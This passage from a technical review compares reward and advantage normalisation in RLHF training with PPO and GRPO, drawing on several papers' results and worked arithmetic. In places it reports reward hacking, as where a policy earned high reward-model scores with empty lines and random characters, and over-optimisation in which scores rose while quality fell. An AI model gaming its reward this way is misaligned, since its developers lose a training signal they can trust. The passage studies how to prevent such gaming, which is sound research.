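The clearest report of normalisation stabilising a language-model run is *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson, 2025), which trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to summarise rulings of Iceland's supreme court. In the first PPO runs, the policy quickly learned to get high scores with empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings. The KL divergence spiked and the rewards became inflated. Harðarson and colleagues then used fixed statistics to rescale the reward model's output so that it had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training. Training became much more stable, but learning was slow, even over 20 epochs.

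If the reward's original standard deviation was above 1, normalising it strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward, which would explain both the stability and the slow learning. The rescaling was fixed, so it can't have worked by tracking drift in the reward. Harðarson and colleagues don't report the original standard deviation, and they attribute the slow learning to PPO's conservative updates. They also describe the improvement only in prose, so it's hard to tell whether anything else changed between the early runs and the final one.

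The stable run didn't improve the summaries' ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with human-written summaries. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, fell from 0.283 to 0.269 after PPO, whereas direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of preference pairs raised it to 0.338.

A lawyer ranked five models' summaries of 25 rulings and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The PPO model had the best average rank (2.20), just ahead of the same model before PPO (2.36), and the model with the highest ROUGE score came last (3.68). The gap between 2.20 and 2.36 is too small to show that PPO helped, but the ranking suggests that the PPO model's lower ROUGE score is weak evidence that PPO made the summaries worse.

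### Whitening and shorter summaries

Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward whitening on their Reddit summaries. With whitening, the policy wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written ones less often. But whitening made little difference when they compared summaries of similar length. The preference rate of their PPO policies generally rose with length, either because GPT-3.5 favours longer summaries or because longer ones are better. The lower preference rate with whitening therefore seems to be mostly due to the summaries being shorter.

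Their code offers a possible reason for the shorter summaries. It subtracts the mean $m$ of the rewards, divides by their standard deviation $s$ and then adds $m$ back:

$$\frac{r_t-m}{s}+m = \frac{r_t}{s} + m\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

The last term is the same for every token, so more of it accumulates over a longer response. The rewards here are per-token and mostly near zero, so their standard deviation is usually much smaller than that of the scores.

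If summaries are 40 tokens long and their scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the token rewards, ignoring KL penalties, have a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.565. Whitening multiplies the score by 1.77 and subtracts about 0.058 from every token's reward. Ten extra tokens therefore lower a summary's total whitened reward by 0.58, as much as a drop of 0.33 in the raw score would.

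This acts as a small length penalty when the average reward is positive and a small length bonus when it is negative. Huang and colleagues don't investigate the cause, so this explanation is a guess. It could be tested by dividing by $s$ without subtracting and restoring the mean, which would remove only the constant term.

### One mean for every position

Subtracting a mean matters much more when a response receives several rewards. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards* splits a response into segments, short runs of tokens that belong together, and scores each one with a reward model. It then normalises the scores, divides each score evenly among the tokens in its segment and subtracts the KL penalty.

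The paper compares three ways of normalising rewards, all using fixed statistics from a calibration set, with leaving the rewards unchanged. All four runs trained Phi3-mini Instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and other language models judged the answers on three benchmarks.

| Statistics for segment rewards | AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
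|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 19.6% | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| One mean and deviation for all segments | 17.3% | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Mean and deviation of final segments | 20.3% | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Mean and deviation that depend on position | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |

The paper's explanation is that reward levels vary with position. Responses often begin with a greeting or another phrase that contains little information, which the reward model scores low. Subtracting the overall mean makes these scores strongly negative, so PPO discourages such phrases even where they belong. The position-dependent version instead fits the mean and standard deviation as linear functions of $\log p$, where $p$ is the segment's relative position in the response, using 60,000 sampled data points.

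Using a single mean for all rewards did worse than leaving them unnormalised on two benchmarks and better on the third. Position-dependent statistics gave a large gain, and segment rewards were worth using only with them, since ordinary PPO with one score per response reached 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, better than segment rewards with any of the simpler choices. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the mean from that of the standard deviation, and it doesn't directly test the explanation about greetings.

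This problem doesn't arise for a reward model that scores only whole responses, because every score belongs to the same position. The analogous problem there is that reward levels differ between prompts.

### Running normalisation and bounded rewards

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared running normalisation with methods that limit how much reward a response can receive. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 examples, and normalised or reshaped the score before subtracting the KL penalty. All runs also used batch advantage normalisation. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers against those of the supervised model that PPO started from.

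| Reward | Win rate adjusted for length, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |

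Normalising the reward with running statistics didn't help. The reward model's score kept rising while the win rate fell, as with raw scores. This is over-optimisation, which rescaling can slow only indirectly. Every run also normalised its advantages, so the overall size of the reward had little effect on the policy's updates.

The failure of clipping is more surprising, because clipping does bound the reward. But when the policy raises its average score, the running mean and the upper limit rise too, so there is always more to gain from a higher raw score. A fixed ceiling doesn't have this problem, and in a separate experiment Fu and colleagues found that fixed ceilings on the raw score considerably reduced over-optimisation.

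Their own method, Preference as Reward, compares each response with one or more answers from the reference model to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big),$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, not a standard deviation. The result is the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the response to a reference answer. It can't exceed 1, and it flattens out as the response pulls ahead. The subtraction also cancels any reward level that depends only on the prompt, which a running mean over all prompts can't do. Fu and colleagues used ten reference answers by default but got similar results with one. Versions without the subtraction had lower win rates.

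Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should have an upper bound, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their results fit that conclusion, but differences in the effective KL penalty could also explain much of them. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005, while Lin and colleagues saw early collapses with coefficients below 0.05. If the running minimum and maximum were −5 and 10, rescaling by them would divide the score by 15 and give the same balance between reward and KL penalty as raw scores with a coefficient of 0.075.

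Preference as Reward also strengthens the penalty, and does so more as the score rises. The logistic function has a slope of 0.25 at zero and about 0.045 at three, so the equivalent coefficient grows from 0.02 to about 0.11. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores lowered the reward and improved the win rate. But their benchmark comparison doesn't include such a run, so it can't show how much a bounded reward adds to a well-chosen penalty.

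Over a second epoch, the win rate fell for the minimum-maximum method but stayed fairly stable for Preference as Reward. Either explanation is consistent with this. With the minimum-maximum method, a new record score extends the range but still earns the full reward of 1, whereas the logistic function in Preference as Reward gives almost no extra reward for raising a score that is already very high. Very high scores were also the least reliable, as the reward model's estimated preference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements reasonably well up to about 0.8 but less well above that.

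Fu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why bounded rewards make the critic's task easier. They prove that if every token's reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is a million, and with the usual factor of 1 there is no limit. A simpler and better argument is that a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so when the KL penalties are small, the critic's targets are never large.

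Tests on a second dataset partly support the idea about the critic. With PPO on raw scores, Gemma2-9B's reward collapsed after about 2,600 steps and its win rate fell to zero, while the run with Preference as Reward stayed stable. The results were similar for Llama3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B-Base was stable with either reward. The benefit was generally smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. These tests compared Preference as Reward only with raw scores, so they don't show whether running normalisation would have prevented the collapses.

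## Normalising the advantage

Batch advantage normalisation rescales the advantage, the number that multiplies each token's gradient. Unlike a running reward normaliser, it takes full effect within the current batch and does not change the critic's targets. It can therefore prevent a jump in reward scale from affecting the policy, but it does not correct errors in the critic's predictions.

### Which advantages share a mean

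The formula for batch advantage normalisation works for any set, or pool, $P$ of advantages, using the pool's mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$. The pool can come from a minibatch (the part of a batch that one gradient step uses), the whole batch, or the responses to a single prompt. *REINFORCE++* credits the whole-batch version to a large 2020 empirical study of reinforcement learning by Andrychowicz and colleagues.

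Small pools give noisy statistics. With eight independent responses and normally distributed advantages, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.35 standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by about 25%. With 512 responses, the errors are about 0.04 standard deviations and 3%. Tokens from the same response tend to have similar advantages, so thousands of tokens from eight responses give estimates little better than those from eight independent values. Normalising by minibatch can also give the same token a positive advantage in one pass and a negative one in the next, if PPO makes several passes over a batch and shuffles the minibatches each time.

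Training programs usually split a batch across many GPUs. If each GPU normalises only its own share, the pools are small again. To avoid this, the GPUs only have to exchange three sums:

```
n    = sum over GPUs of sum(mask)
s1   = sum over GPUs of sum(mask * adv)
s2   = sum over GPUs of sum(mask * adv^2)
mean = s1 / n
sd   = sqrt(max(s2/n - mean^2, 0))
adv  = mask * (adv - mean) / max(sd, floor)
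```

The mask is 1 for tokens that the policy generated and 0 for padding, which fills the unused positions when responses of different lengths share one rectangular array. Leaving out the mask can change the direction of the update. If a program puts the three-token response from the first worked example in a row of ten positions and counts the seven padding positions as zeros, the advantages become 2.04, 1.60 and 0.73 instead of 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34, so the third changes sign. In a large batch whose mean is already near zero, only the sizes change. If half the positions are padding, every advantage is 41% too large, and this error varies with response lengths.

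Programs also differ in whether they normalise advantages over tokens or over responses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) normalises PPO's advantages over all tokens in the batch, while *REINFORCE++* describes statistics over all sampled responses. The choice matters when length and reward are related. Suppose half the responses are correct, earn 1 and have 100 tokens, and the other half are incorrect, earn 0 and have 300. The mean reward is 0.5 over responses but 0.25 over tokens. Normalising over tokens therefore gives each token of a correct response an advantage three times as large in magnitude as that of each token of an incorrect one.

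### What a common mean and scale can remove

Subtracting the mean removes any error that is the same for every token in the pool, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any common scale. If all advantages suddenly become ten times as large, the normalised ones don't change. Without normalisation, the jump would make Adam take steps several times too large for the next hundred updates or more.

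Normalising advantages also preserves the balance between the score and the KL penalty if the penalty is part of the reward, as in the PPO algorithm described earlier. The advantage then includes both, so the division scales them equally. GRPO instead adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. Dividing only the advantages by $\sigma_P$ then shifts the balance as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma_P$ would, as also happens when a program normalises the score alone.

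Centring the advantages removes only part of the error caused by a critic that lags behind a shift in the reward. In the earlier example, where the critic underestimates returns by 2 on a 100-token response and $\lambda=0.95$, centring subtracts the mean error, which is about 0.40.

| Position | Last token | 10 tokens earlier | 20 earlier | 50 earlier | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error before centring | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
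| Error after centring | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.39 |

Normalising the advantage does not change the bias towards stopping early. The last 32 tokens of every response still get an undeserved push up, and the first 68 now get an undeserved push down.

Dividing by the standard deviation can then make the remaining error larger. The errors in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.50. If the correct advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of the errors, the computed advantages have a standard deviation of 1.12, and division shrinks the error at the last token from 1.60 to 1.43. If the correct advantages have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the combined figure is 0.54 and the error grows to 2.96. After normalisation, critic lag therefore does the most damage when the policy has little left to learn from the batch.

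A $\lambda$ closer to 1 helps more than centring. Wei and colleagues use $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the response length and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0.1 and 1.5 in their experiments. With $\alpha=1.5$ and 100 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.993. With the same lag of 2, the errors after centring are then only 0.54 at the last token and −0.43 at the first, and the bias towards stopping twenty tokens early falls from 1.28 to 0.25. At $\lambda=1$, centring removes the error completely if the critic lags by the same amount on every prompt.

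If the lag differs between prompts, subtracting a common mean redistributes the error across them, much as subtracting an overall mean reward does. In the earlier example, where chat scores rise by 4 and coding scores stay the same, centring would turn advantage errors of 4 and 0 into 2 and −2, assuming $\lambda=1$ and equal numbers of chat and coding tokens.

### Rare outcomes and nearly solved batches

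In a pool of $N$ values, no normalised value can be further from zero than $\sqrt{N-1}$, and a value reaches this limit when it differs from all the others and the others are equal. If there is no critic and 255 of 256 responses receive a reward of 1 while the other receives 0, the mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation is 0.062, so the failed response gets an advantage of about −16 and each successful one gets 0.06.

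The failure was already 255 times as far from the mean as each success, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the balance within the batch, but it does change how much the batch counts compared with others. The division doubles the advantages in a batch where half the responses fail, since the standard deviation there is 0.5, and multiplies them by 16 in the nearly solved batch. If the one failure came from a fault in the program that checks the answers, training takes a large step based on that error. With a learned reward, a rare fixed penalty, such as −1 for a missing end-of-text token, can have a similar effect once ordinary scores have become nearly equal.

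Suppose the 256 responses consist of eight for each of 32 prompts. The table compares four ways of computing the advantage for the failure, the seven successes on the same prompt, and the 248 successes on other prompts.

| Method | The failure | Successes, same prompt | Successes, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean and deviation | −15.97 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Group mean and deviation | −2.65 | 0.38 | 0 |
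| Group mean, batch deviation | −14.97 | 2.14 | 0 |
| Group mean, no division | −0.88 | 0.13 | 0 |

Among the methods that divide by a standard deviation, using the group's own limits an outlier most, because the group is small. *REINFORCE++* describes whole-batch statistics as robust to outliers. The estimates are robust when the batch contains many varied rewards, but a large pool also permits much larger normalised values. Setting a minimum standard deviation or limiting the normalised advantage to, for example, ±5 would reduce the problem. The constant that prevents division by zero is too small to help.

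### Subtracting a group mean and dividing by a group deviation

Subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses to the same prompt removes any reward level that depends only on the prompt, which subtracting a batch mean can't do. If average scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and scores for the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1, then 80% of the variance in batch-normalised rewards reflects which prompt a response belongs to. That variance is mainly noise in the training signal, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets.

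In ordinary PPO, a well-trained critic removes most of this variation, so batch normalisation without a critic is a harder case than batch normalisation in PPO. PPO also often samples one response per prompt, which leaves no group to compare.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards discards information about how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.1 means that people prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%. In a group of two, normalisation turns either pair of scores into +1 and −1, so a near tie has as much weight in the policy update as a clear preference.

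With larger groups, the division gives each prompt its own weight. If a prompt's answers are either right or wrong and the policy is right with probability $p$, the deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without the division, training on this prompt follows the gradient of $p$. With it, training follows

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

The weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and about 10 for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. This weighting can reverse the ranking of two policies. A policy with success rates of 99% and 50% on two prompts averages 74.5%, while one with rates of 90% and 62% averages 76%. But the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is 4.51 for the first policy and 4.31 for the second, so training with group deviations would favour the worse one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed omitting the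 division for this reason, and the resulting variant of GRPO is called Dr. GRPO.

A compromise is to subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This removes prompt-specific reward levels and gives all prompts the same divisor. A batch with few mixed groups can still produce large advantages, as the table of outliers illustrates.

### What the proofs establish

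*REINFORCE++* proves that group normalisation is biased. The proof assumes rewards $r_i=\theta+\varepsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the prompt's true average reward and the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normal. For a given $\varepsilon_i$, the normalised advantage does not equal $\varepsilon_i$ on average, because a response with an unusually high reward also raises the group's standard deviation, which shrinks its own advantage. In a large batch, one response hardly affects the standard deviation.

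But by this definition, any division is biased. In an infinitely large batch, the normalised advantage is $\varepsilon_i/\sigma$, which equals $\varepsilon_i$ only if $\sigma$ is 1. A common factor of $1/\sigma$ is harmless because it doesn't change the direction of the update. The useful part of the argument is that the divisor shouldn't depend on the response it divides. Larger groups would also fix this dependence, but not the unequal weighting of prompts.

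When a group's rewards are nearly equal, the tiny divisor gives trivial differences more weight, so random variation in the reward model's scores counts as much as real differences in quality. The paper argues that the divisor also makes the advantages explode, but they can't exceed 1.73 in a group of four or 2.65 in a group of eight.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) examine in *SeeUPO* which kinds of normalisation preserve PPO's theoretical guarantee that no update makes the policy worse. The guarantee assumes exact advantages and a perfectly optimised objective. They argue that batch normalisation preserves it because the batch mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$ are fixed during the update and can't change which new policy scores best. They also prove that their condition for the guarantee fails when advantages are divided by their group's standard deviation, unless that deviation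 equals 1 for every group.

That condition is too strict. A deviation of 2 for every prompt would fail it, but dividing the whole objective by 2 does not change which policy is best. If a policy could adjust its answers to each prompt independently, even different divisors would leave the best policy unchanged, because the policy could maximise the objective for each prompt separately. Group deviations matter in practice because all prompts share the same network weights, so improving the answers to one prompt may worsen the answers to another.

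The claim about batch normalisation holds for the division, but not exactly for the subtraction. PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, and subtracting a mean can change that sign. In an example from the same paper, a good action has a true advantage of 2 and a bad one has −5. These average to zero if the policy picks the good action with probability 5/7, or 0.714. With the probability ratio clipped at 0.8 and 1.2, the objective is highest when the new probability of the good action is 0.857 or more. If we subtract 10 from both advantages, it is highest at 0.771, so the step from 0.714 is only 40% as large. Both steps go in the right direction, and a real batch mean is usually much smaller than this relative to the spread of the advantages. Subtracting the batch mean therefore probably does little harm, although it can change the update.

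Hu and colleagues argue from their example that adding 10 makes PPO raise the bad action's probability by up to 20%. That would happen if the batch contained only the bad action. If the batch contains both actions in their expected proportions, the two can't both become more likely, and the best new probability of the good action is again 0.857.

### What each experiment changed

In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several common reinforcement learning tricks for mathematical reasoning, including different normalisations. The comparisons below draw on this paper and those above.

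| Comparison | Critic | Reward | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REINFORCE++*, chat | None | Learned | Batch normalisation with one response per prompt, or GRPO with four |
| *REINFORCE++*, tool use | Only in the PPO run | Correct answer | Group mean with batch deviation, GRPO, or PPO |
| Hu and colleagues, software tasks | None | Task outcome | Group mean, then no division, group deviation or batch deviation |
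| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | None | Correct answer | Batch mean with or without division; group mean with either deviation |
| Wei and colleagues, control tasks | None in this comparison | Simulator's reward | GRPO with or without group deviation |
| Wei and colleagues, language models | Only in the PPO runs | Correct answer or tests passed | PPO with batch normalisation, or GRPO |

None of these comparisons tests PPO with a critic and a learned reward both with and without batch advantage normalisation. They can show how different divisors affect a policy, but not how much normalisation helps in the kind of run this report mainly covers.

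The one experiment with a learned reward used 20,000 prompts to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward model was trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, batch normalisation scored 46.7 and GRPO 46.8. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the other responses to its prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored 44.6. *REINFORCE++* reports no uncertainty for these scores.

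KL divergence rose much faster under GRPO, which the paper interprets as a sign of reward hacking, but the nearly equal benchmark scores give little support to that reading. GRPO also sampled more responses per prompt and, in its usual form, applies the KL penalty in the loss using a different estimator. Any of these differences could have let the policy move further from the reference model.

Hu and colleagues compared three versions of advantage normalisation, which all first subtracted the group mean and differed only in the divisor. They trained Qwen3-14B to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and in the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a benchmark of calls to software functions. Each batch contained 32 tasks with eight attempts each.

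| Divisor | AppWorld, average success | BFCL v4, average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 54.3% |
| Group deviation | 62.4% | 58.2% |
| Batch deviation | 63.6% | 58.0% |

Dividing helped a lot on AppWorld, but it made hardly any difference which deviation the program used, so the theoretical case against group deviations had no visible effect here. The large gain from dividing is harder to explain, since Adam mostly cancels a constant scale. The KL penalty may be one reason. If it was a separate term in the loss, leaving small advantages undivided would have given it more weight, although its coefficient was only 0.002. Another reason may be that the size of the advantages changed during training. The paper gives one result per setting, so chance may also have contributed. The undivided version's two BFCL scores, for average success and for success within four attempts, exactly match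 those of a run in a separate comparison of update orders, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on easy problems. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models without a critic, sampling eight responses to each of 128 problems per batch, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. With batch normalisation on easy problems, the policy soon gave mostly uniform answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards fell sharply. Removing the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and raised accuracy. On hard problems the standard deviation stayed higher, and removing the division made little difference. This is consistent with the effect of the division on nearly solved batches, where it gives the few remaining failures very large advantages.

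In the same paper, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation gave higher accuracy than dividing by the group standard deviation, for both model sizes. The paper's explanation is that the batch deviation makes gradients smaller and prevents excessive updates. Whether it does so depends on how the program computes it. If the program uses the advantages after subtracting group means, as *REINFORCE++* does, groups with identical rewards contribute zeros, which lower the batch deviation. If only a quarter of the groups have differing rewards, each with a deviation of 0.4, the batch deviation is 0.2 and the updates are twice as large as with group deviations. If the program uses the raw rewards, differences between problems raise the batch deviation, which makes the explanation more plausible.

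The result on easy problems also weakens the case that small divisors fully explain the instability. With rewards of 0 and 1, a mixed group of eight always has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, while the batch deviation can be much smaller. If small divisors were the whole problem, dividing by the batch deviation should have worked worse on easy problems than dividing by the group deviation. Subtracting a batch mean instead of a group mean may have contributed to the instability.

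Two pieces of advice about reward scale conflict with the normalisation formula. Liu and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation gives more stable improvement when the reward scale is large. *REINFORCE++* recommends rewards of −1 and 1 over 0 and 1 for its version without a group mean. Normalisation turns both pairs of rewards into the same advantages, unless the reward also contains a term of fixed size, such as a KL penalty. With such a term, the larger rewards give it less weight. Otherwise, the observed differences probably came from random variation between runs.

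Wei and colleagues show most clearly when dividing by the group's standard deviation does harm. They trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions and five random seeds per setting. GRPO with and without the division scored within 0.003 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every batch size except in Pendulum with 25 actions, where GRPO with the division scored lower.

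To find out why, they measured how much the deviation varied between groups. In HalfCheetah and in the longest Pendulum task, the 95th percentile was at most about three times the 5th, so the division gave different starting positions similar weights. In Pendulum with 25 actions, the ratio grew from 22 to 657 during training, so starting positions where every attempt went almost equally well counted as much as those where the policy could still improve. The ratio was even higher with 5 actions, but that task was so easy that the wrong weights did not hurt performance.

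Learned rewards are continuous, like the rewards in these control tasks, so a group's deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. The same ratio is easy to measure on a few hundred prompts before training. A ratio of about 3 would suggest that the choice of divisor hardly matters, while a ratio in the hundreds would be a good reason to divide by the batch deviation or not divide at all.

Most of the remaining evidence for whole-batch statistics comes from reasoning tasks. In *REINFORCE++*, a policy trained with GRPO on 30 competition problems scored 95.0% on them and 0.0% on the following year's problems. A policy trained with batch normalisation scored 71.0% and 2.5%, so it overfitted less, but neither policy generalised well. On logic puzzles, batch normalisation averaged 62.1 and GRPO 55.7, with the gap mainly on the harder puzzles.

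In the tool-use experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation gave an average accuracy of 24.1% over five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. About 70% of the lead over GRPO came from a single benchmark. This method and GRPO also used different KL estimators, so even the rest of the lead can't be attributed to the divisor alone.

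*REINFORCE++* cites three later studies as independent confirmation, but its first author, Jian Hu, also co-wrote one of them, the study by Liu and colleagues. The strongest of the three is probably *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues. According to *REINFORCE++*, they compared the two normalisations in experiments of about 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch statistics slightly better in both efficiency and final performance. The third, *DLER* (2025), reportedly found that when training cut off long answers, accuracy declined with group normalisation but stayed stable with batch normalisation. These results favour batch deviations over group deviations, usually by a small margin.

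Comparisons between complete algorithms are even weaker evidence about normalisation, because the ranking can change while the normalisation stays the same. Wei and colleagues trained language models with batch-normalised PPO and with GRPO at several batch sizes. On mathematics with four responses per update, their best PPO setting averaged 43.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for GRPO. With 1,024 responses, GRPO reached 48.3% and the PPO settings between 46.3% and 48.1%. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 512 attempts per update, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048.

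They attribute the change to the critic, which reduces noise but adds errors of its own. Larger batches also reduce noise, so they make the critic less useful without removing its errors. The tool-use comparison in *REINFORCE++* doesn't vary the batch size, so PPO's last place there could be due to the batch size or the quality of its critic as easily as to how it normalises advantages.

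## Choosing between reward and advantage normalisation

Reward normalisation changes both the critic's targets and the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty. Advantage normalisation changes the size of the policy's update but not the critic's targets.

### A jump in the reward

Suppose four responses, each one token long, score 0, 1, 1 and 2, and there is no KL penalty. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The critic and the moving average have settled on these values. In the next batch, the scores jump to 3, 4, 4 and 5, while the critic still predicts the old mean. The moving average has a decay of 0.99, so it keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the new batch. If the program updates the statistics before using them, the mean becomes 1.03 and the standard deviation 0.77.

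| Quantity | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Raw advantage, with the critic at 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Score after moving-average normalisation | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Advantage after batch normalisation | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

In the run with normalised rewards, the critic predicts 0, because that was the mean normalised reward before the jump. The advantages are therefore 2.6, 3.9, 3.9 and 5.2, and PPO raises the probability of all four responses, including the worst one. Batch advantage normalisation gives the same four numbers as it did before the jump, so the policy's update doesn't change. Subtracting the batch mean removes the critic's error exactly here because the responses are one token long and the critic is equally wrong about all of them. On longer responses with $\lambda$ below 1, the bias towards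 stopping early would remain.

Reward normalisation with such a slow average hardly protects the critic from the jump, though a faster average would help more. The critic's mean squared error rises by a factor of 19 on raw scores, from 0.5 to 9.5, and by a factor of about 16 on normalised scores, from 1 to 15.8. If the critic can move by only 0.2 per batch, it needs 15 batches to catch up on the raw scale and about 12 on the normalised one.

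The standard deviation keeps rising after the jump, as it did with the faster average in the earlier example, but here it takes about 70 batches to reach its peak of 1.66. By then, the gap between the best and worst response has shrunk from 2.8 to 1.2 on the normalised scale, so a KL penalty subtracted after normalisation is stronger relative to the reward.

### A narrowing spread

If the scores after the first batch instead narrow to 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.02, the differences may well be noise in the reward model. The moving average still has a standard deviation of 0.70, so the normalised scores are roughly 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, and the policy barely changes. Batch advantage normalisation again gives −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. It multiplies the differences by 141, so they affect training as strongly as differences of a whole point did.

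The moving average is only safe for a while, because its standard deviation also shrinks if the scores stay this narrow. Normalisation then scales a difference of 0.01 up to 0.17 after 500 batches and to about 1.2 after 1,000. A lower bound on the standard deviation prevents this.

A KL penalty changes the comparison. Suppose the four responses have total penalties of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and the critic predicts the same value for each. Subtracting the penalties from the narrow scores gives 0.50, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.52, which batch normalisation turns into −0.14, −1.41, 1.41 and 0.14. The third response, which stayed closest to the reference model, now has the largest advantage, while the fourth, which has the highest score, has an advantage close to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation still magnifies small differences, but these now come mostly from the penalties, so the update mostly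 pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

After 1,000 narrow batches, by contrast, the moving average turns the scores into about −1.18, 0, 0 and 1.18 before the program subtracts the penalties, so the totals become −1.68, −0.60, −0.40 and 0.68. The reward model's noise then outweighs the KL penalty. In a long run where the spread of scores collapses, I would therefore worry more about an unbounded reward normaliser than about advantage normalisation, though this arithmetic is the only evidence here.

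### When the two methods overlap

Dividing the score by a fixed $\sigma$ before subtracting the KL penalty is equivalent to changing the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\sigma\beta$ and scaling the whole reward by $1/\sigma$. Batch advantage normalisation removes the $1/\sigma$ factor, and a critic that has learned the new scale accounts for any fixed mean the reward normaliser subtracts. Adding a fixed reward normaliser to a run that already normalises its advantages therefore gives the policy the same updates as changing $\beta$ to $\sigma\beta$. This holds for any $\lambda$, because the advantages are linear in the rewards and the critic's predictions, but it requires a discount factor of 1.

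The critic can still learn at a different speed because its targets are in different units. Updating the normalisation statistics during the run also changes the effective KL coefficient, which keeps the KL penalty in proportion to a typical difference between scores. Advantage normalisation instead keeps the balance produced by the raw scores and $\beta$, and only standardises the scale of the resulting advantages.

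Reward normalisation is therefore better for keeping the critic's targets in a reasonable range and for making one value of $\beta$ work with different reward models, while advantage normalisation is better for keeping the policy's updates at a steady size.

### The comparison by Zheng and colleagues

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared reward and advantage normalisation using their 7-billion-parameter chat policy. They tested three operations, each meant to stabilise a quantity inside PPO.

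The first was reward scaling, which divides the reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of past rewards, without subtracting a mean. Training looked much the same with and without it. This contradicted a 2020 finding by Engstrom and colleagues that such details explain much of PPO's success on standard reinforcement learning tasks.

The lack of an effect isn't surprising. These runs apparently had no KL penalty, which Zheng and colleagues introduce afterwards as a separate remedy. Without the penalty, dividing every reward by a slowly changing number only rescales the gradients, and an optimiser such as Adam mostly cancels the rescaling. With a KL penalty, the same division would have changed the effective $\beta$, so the result doesn't apply to runs that use one.

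The second operation subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation and then clipped the result:

$$\tilde r = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

With $\delta=0.3$, training was more stable than with plain PPO, but only temporarily. KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising, which suggested that the policy would still collapse in a longer run. Different values of $\delta$ gave similar results early on. Later, runs with looser clipping changed the policy more and reached higher rewards, though Zheng and colleagues warn that these higher rewards didn't correspond to better answers in human evaluation. They recommend combining loose clipping with another restraint on the policy.

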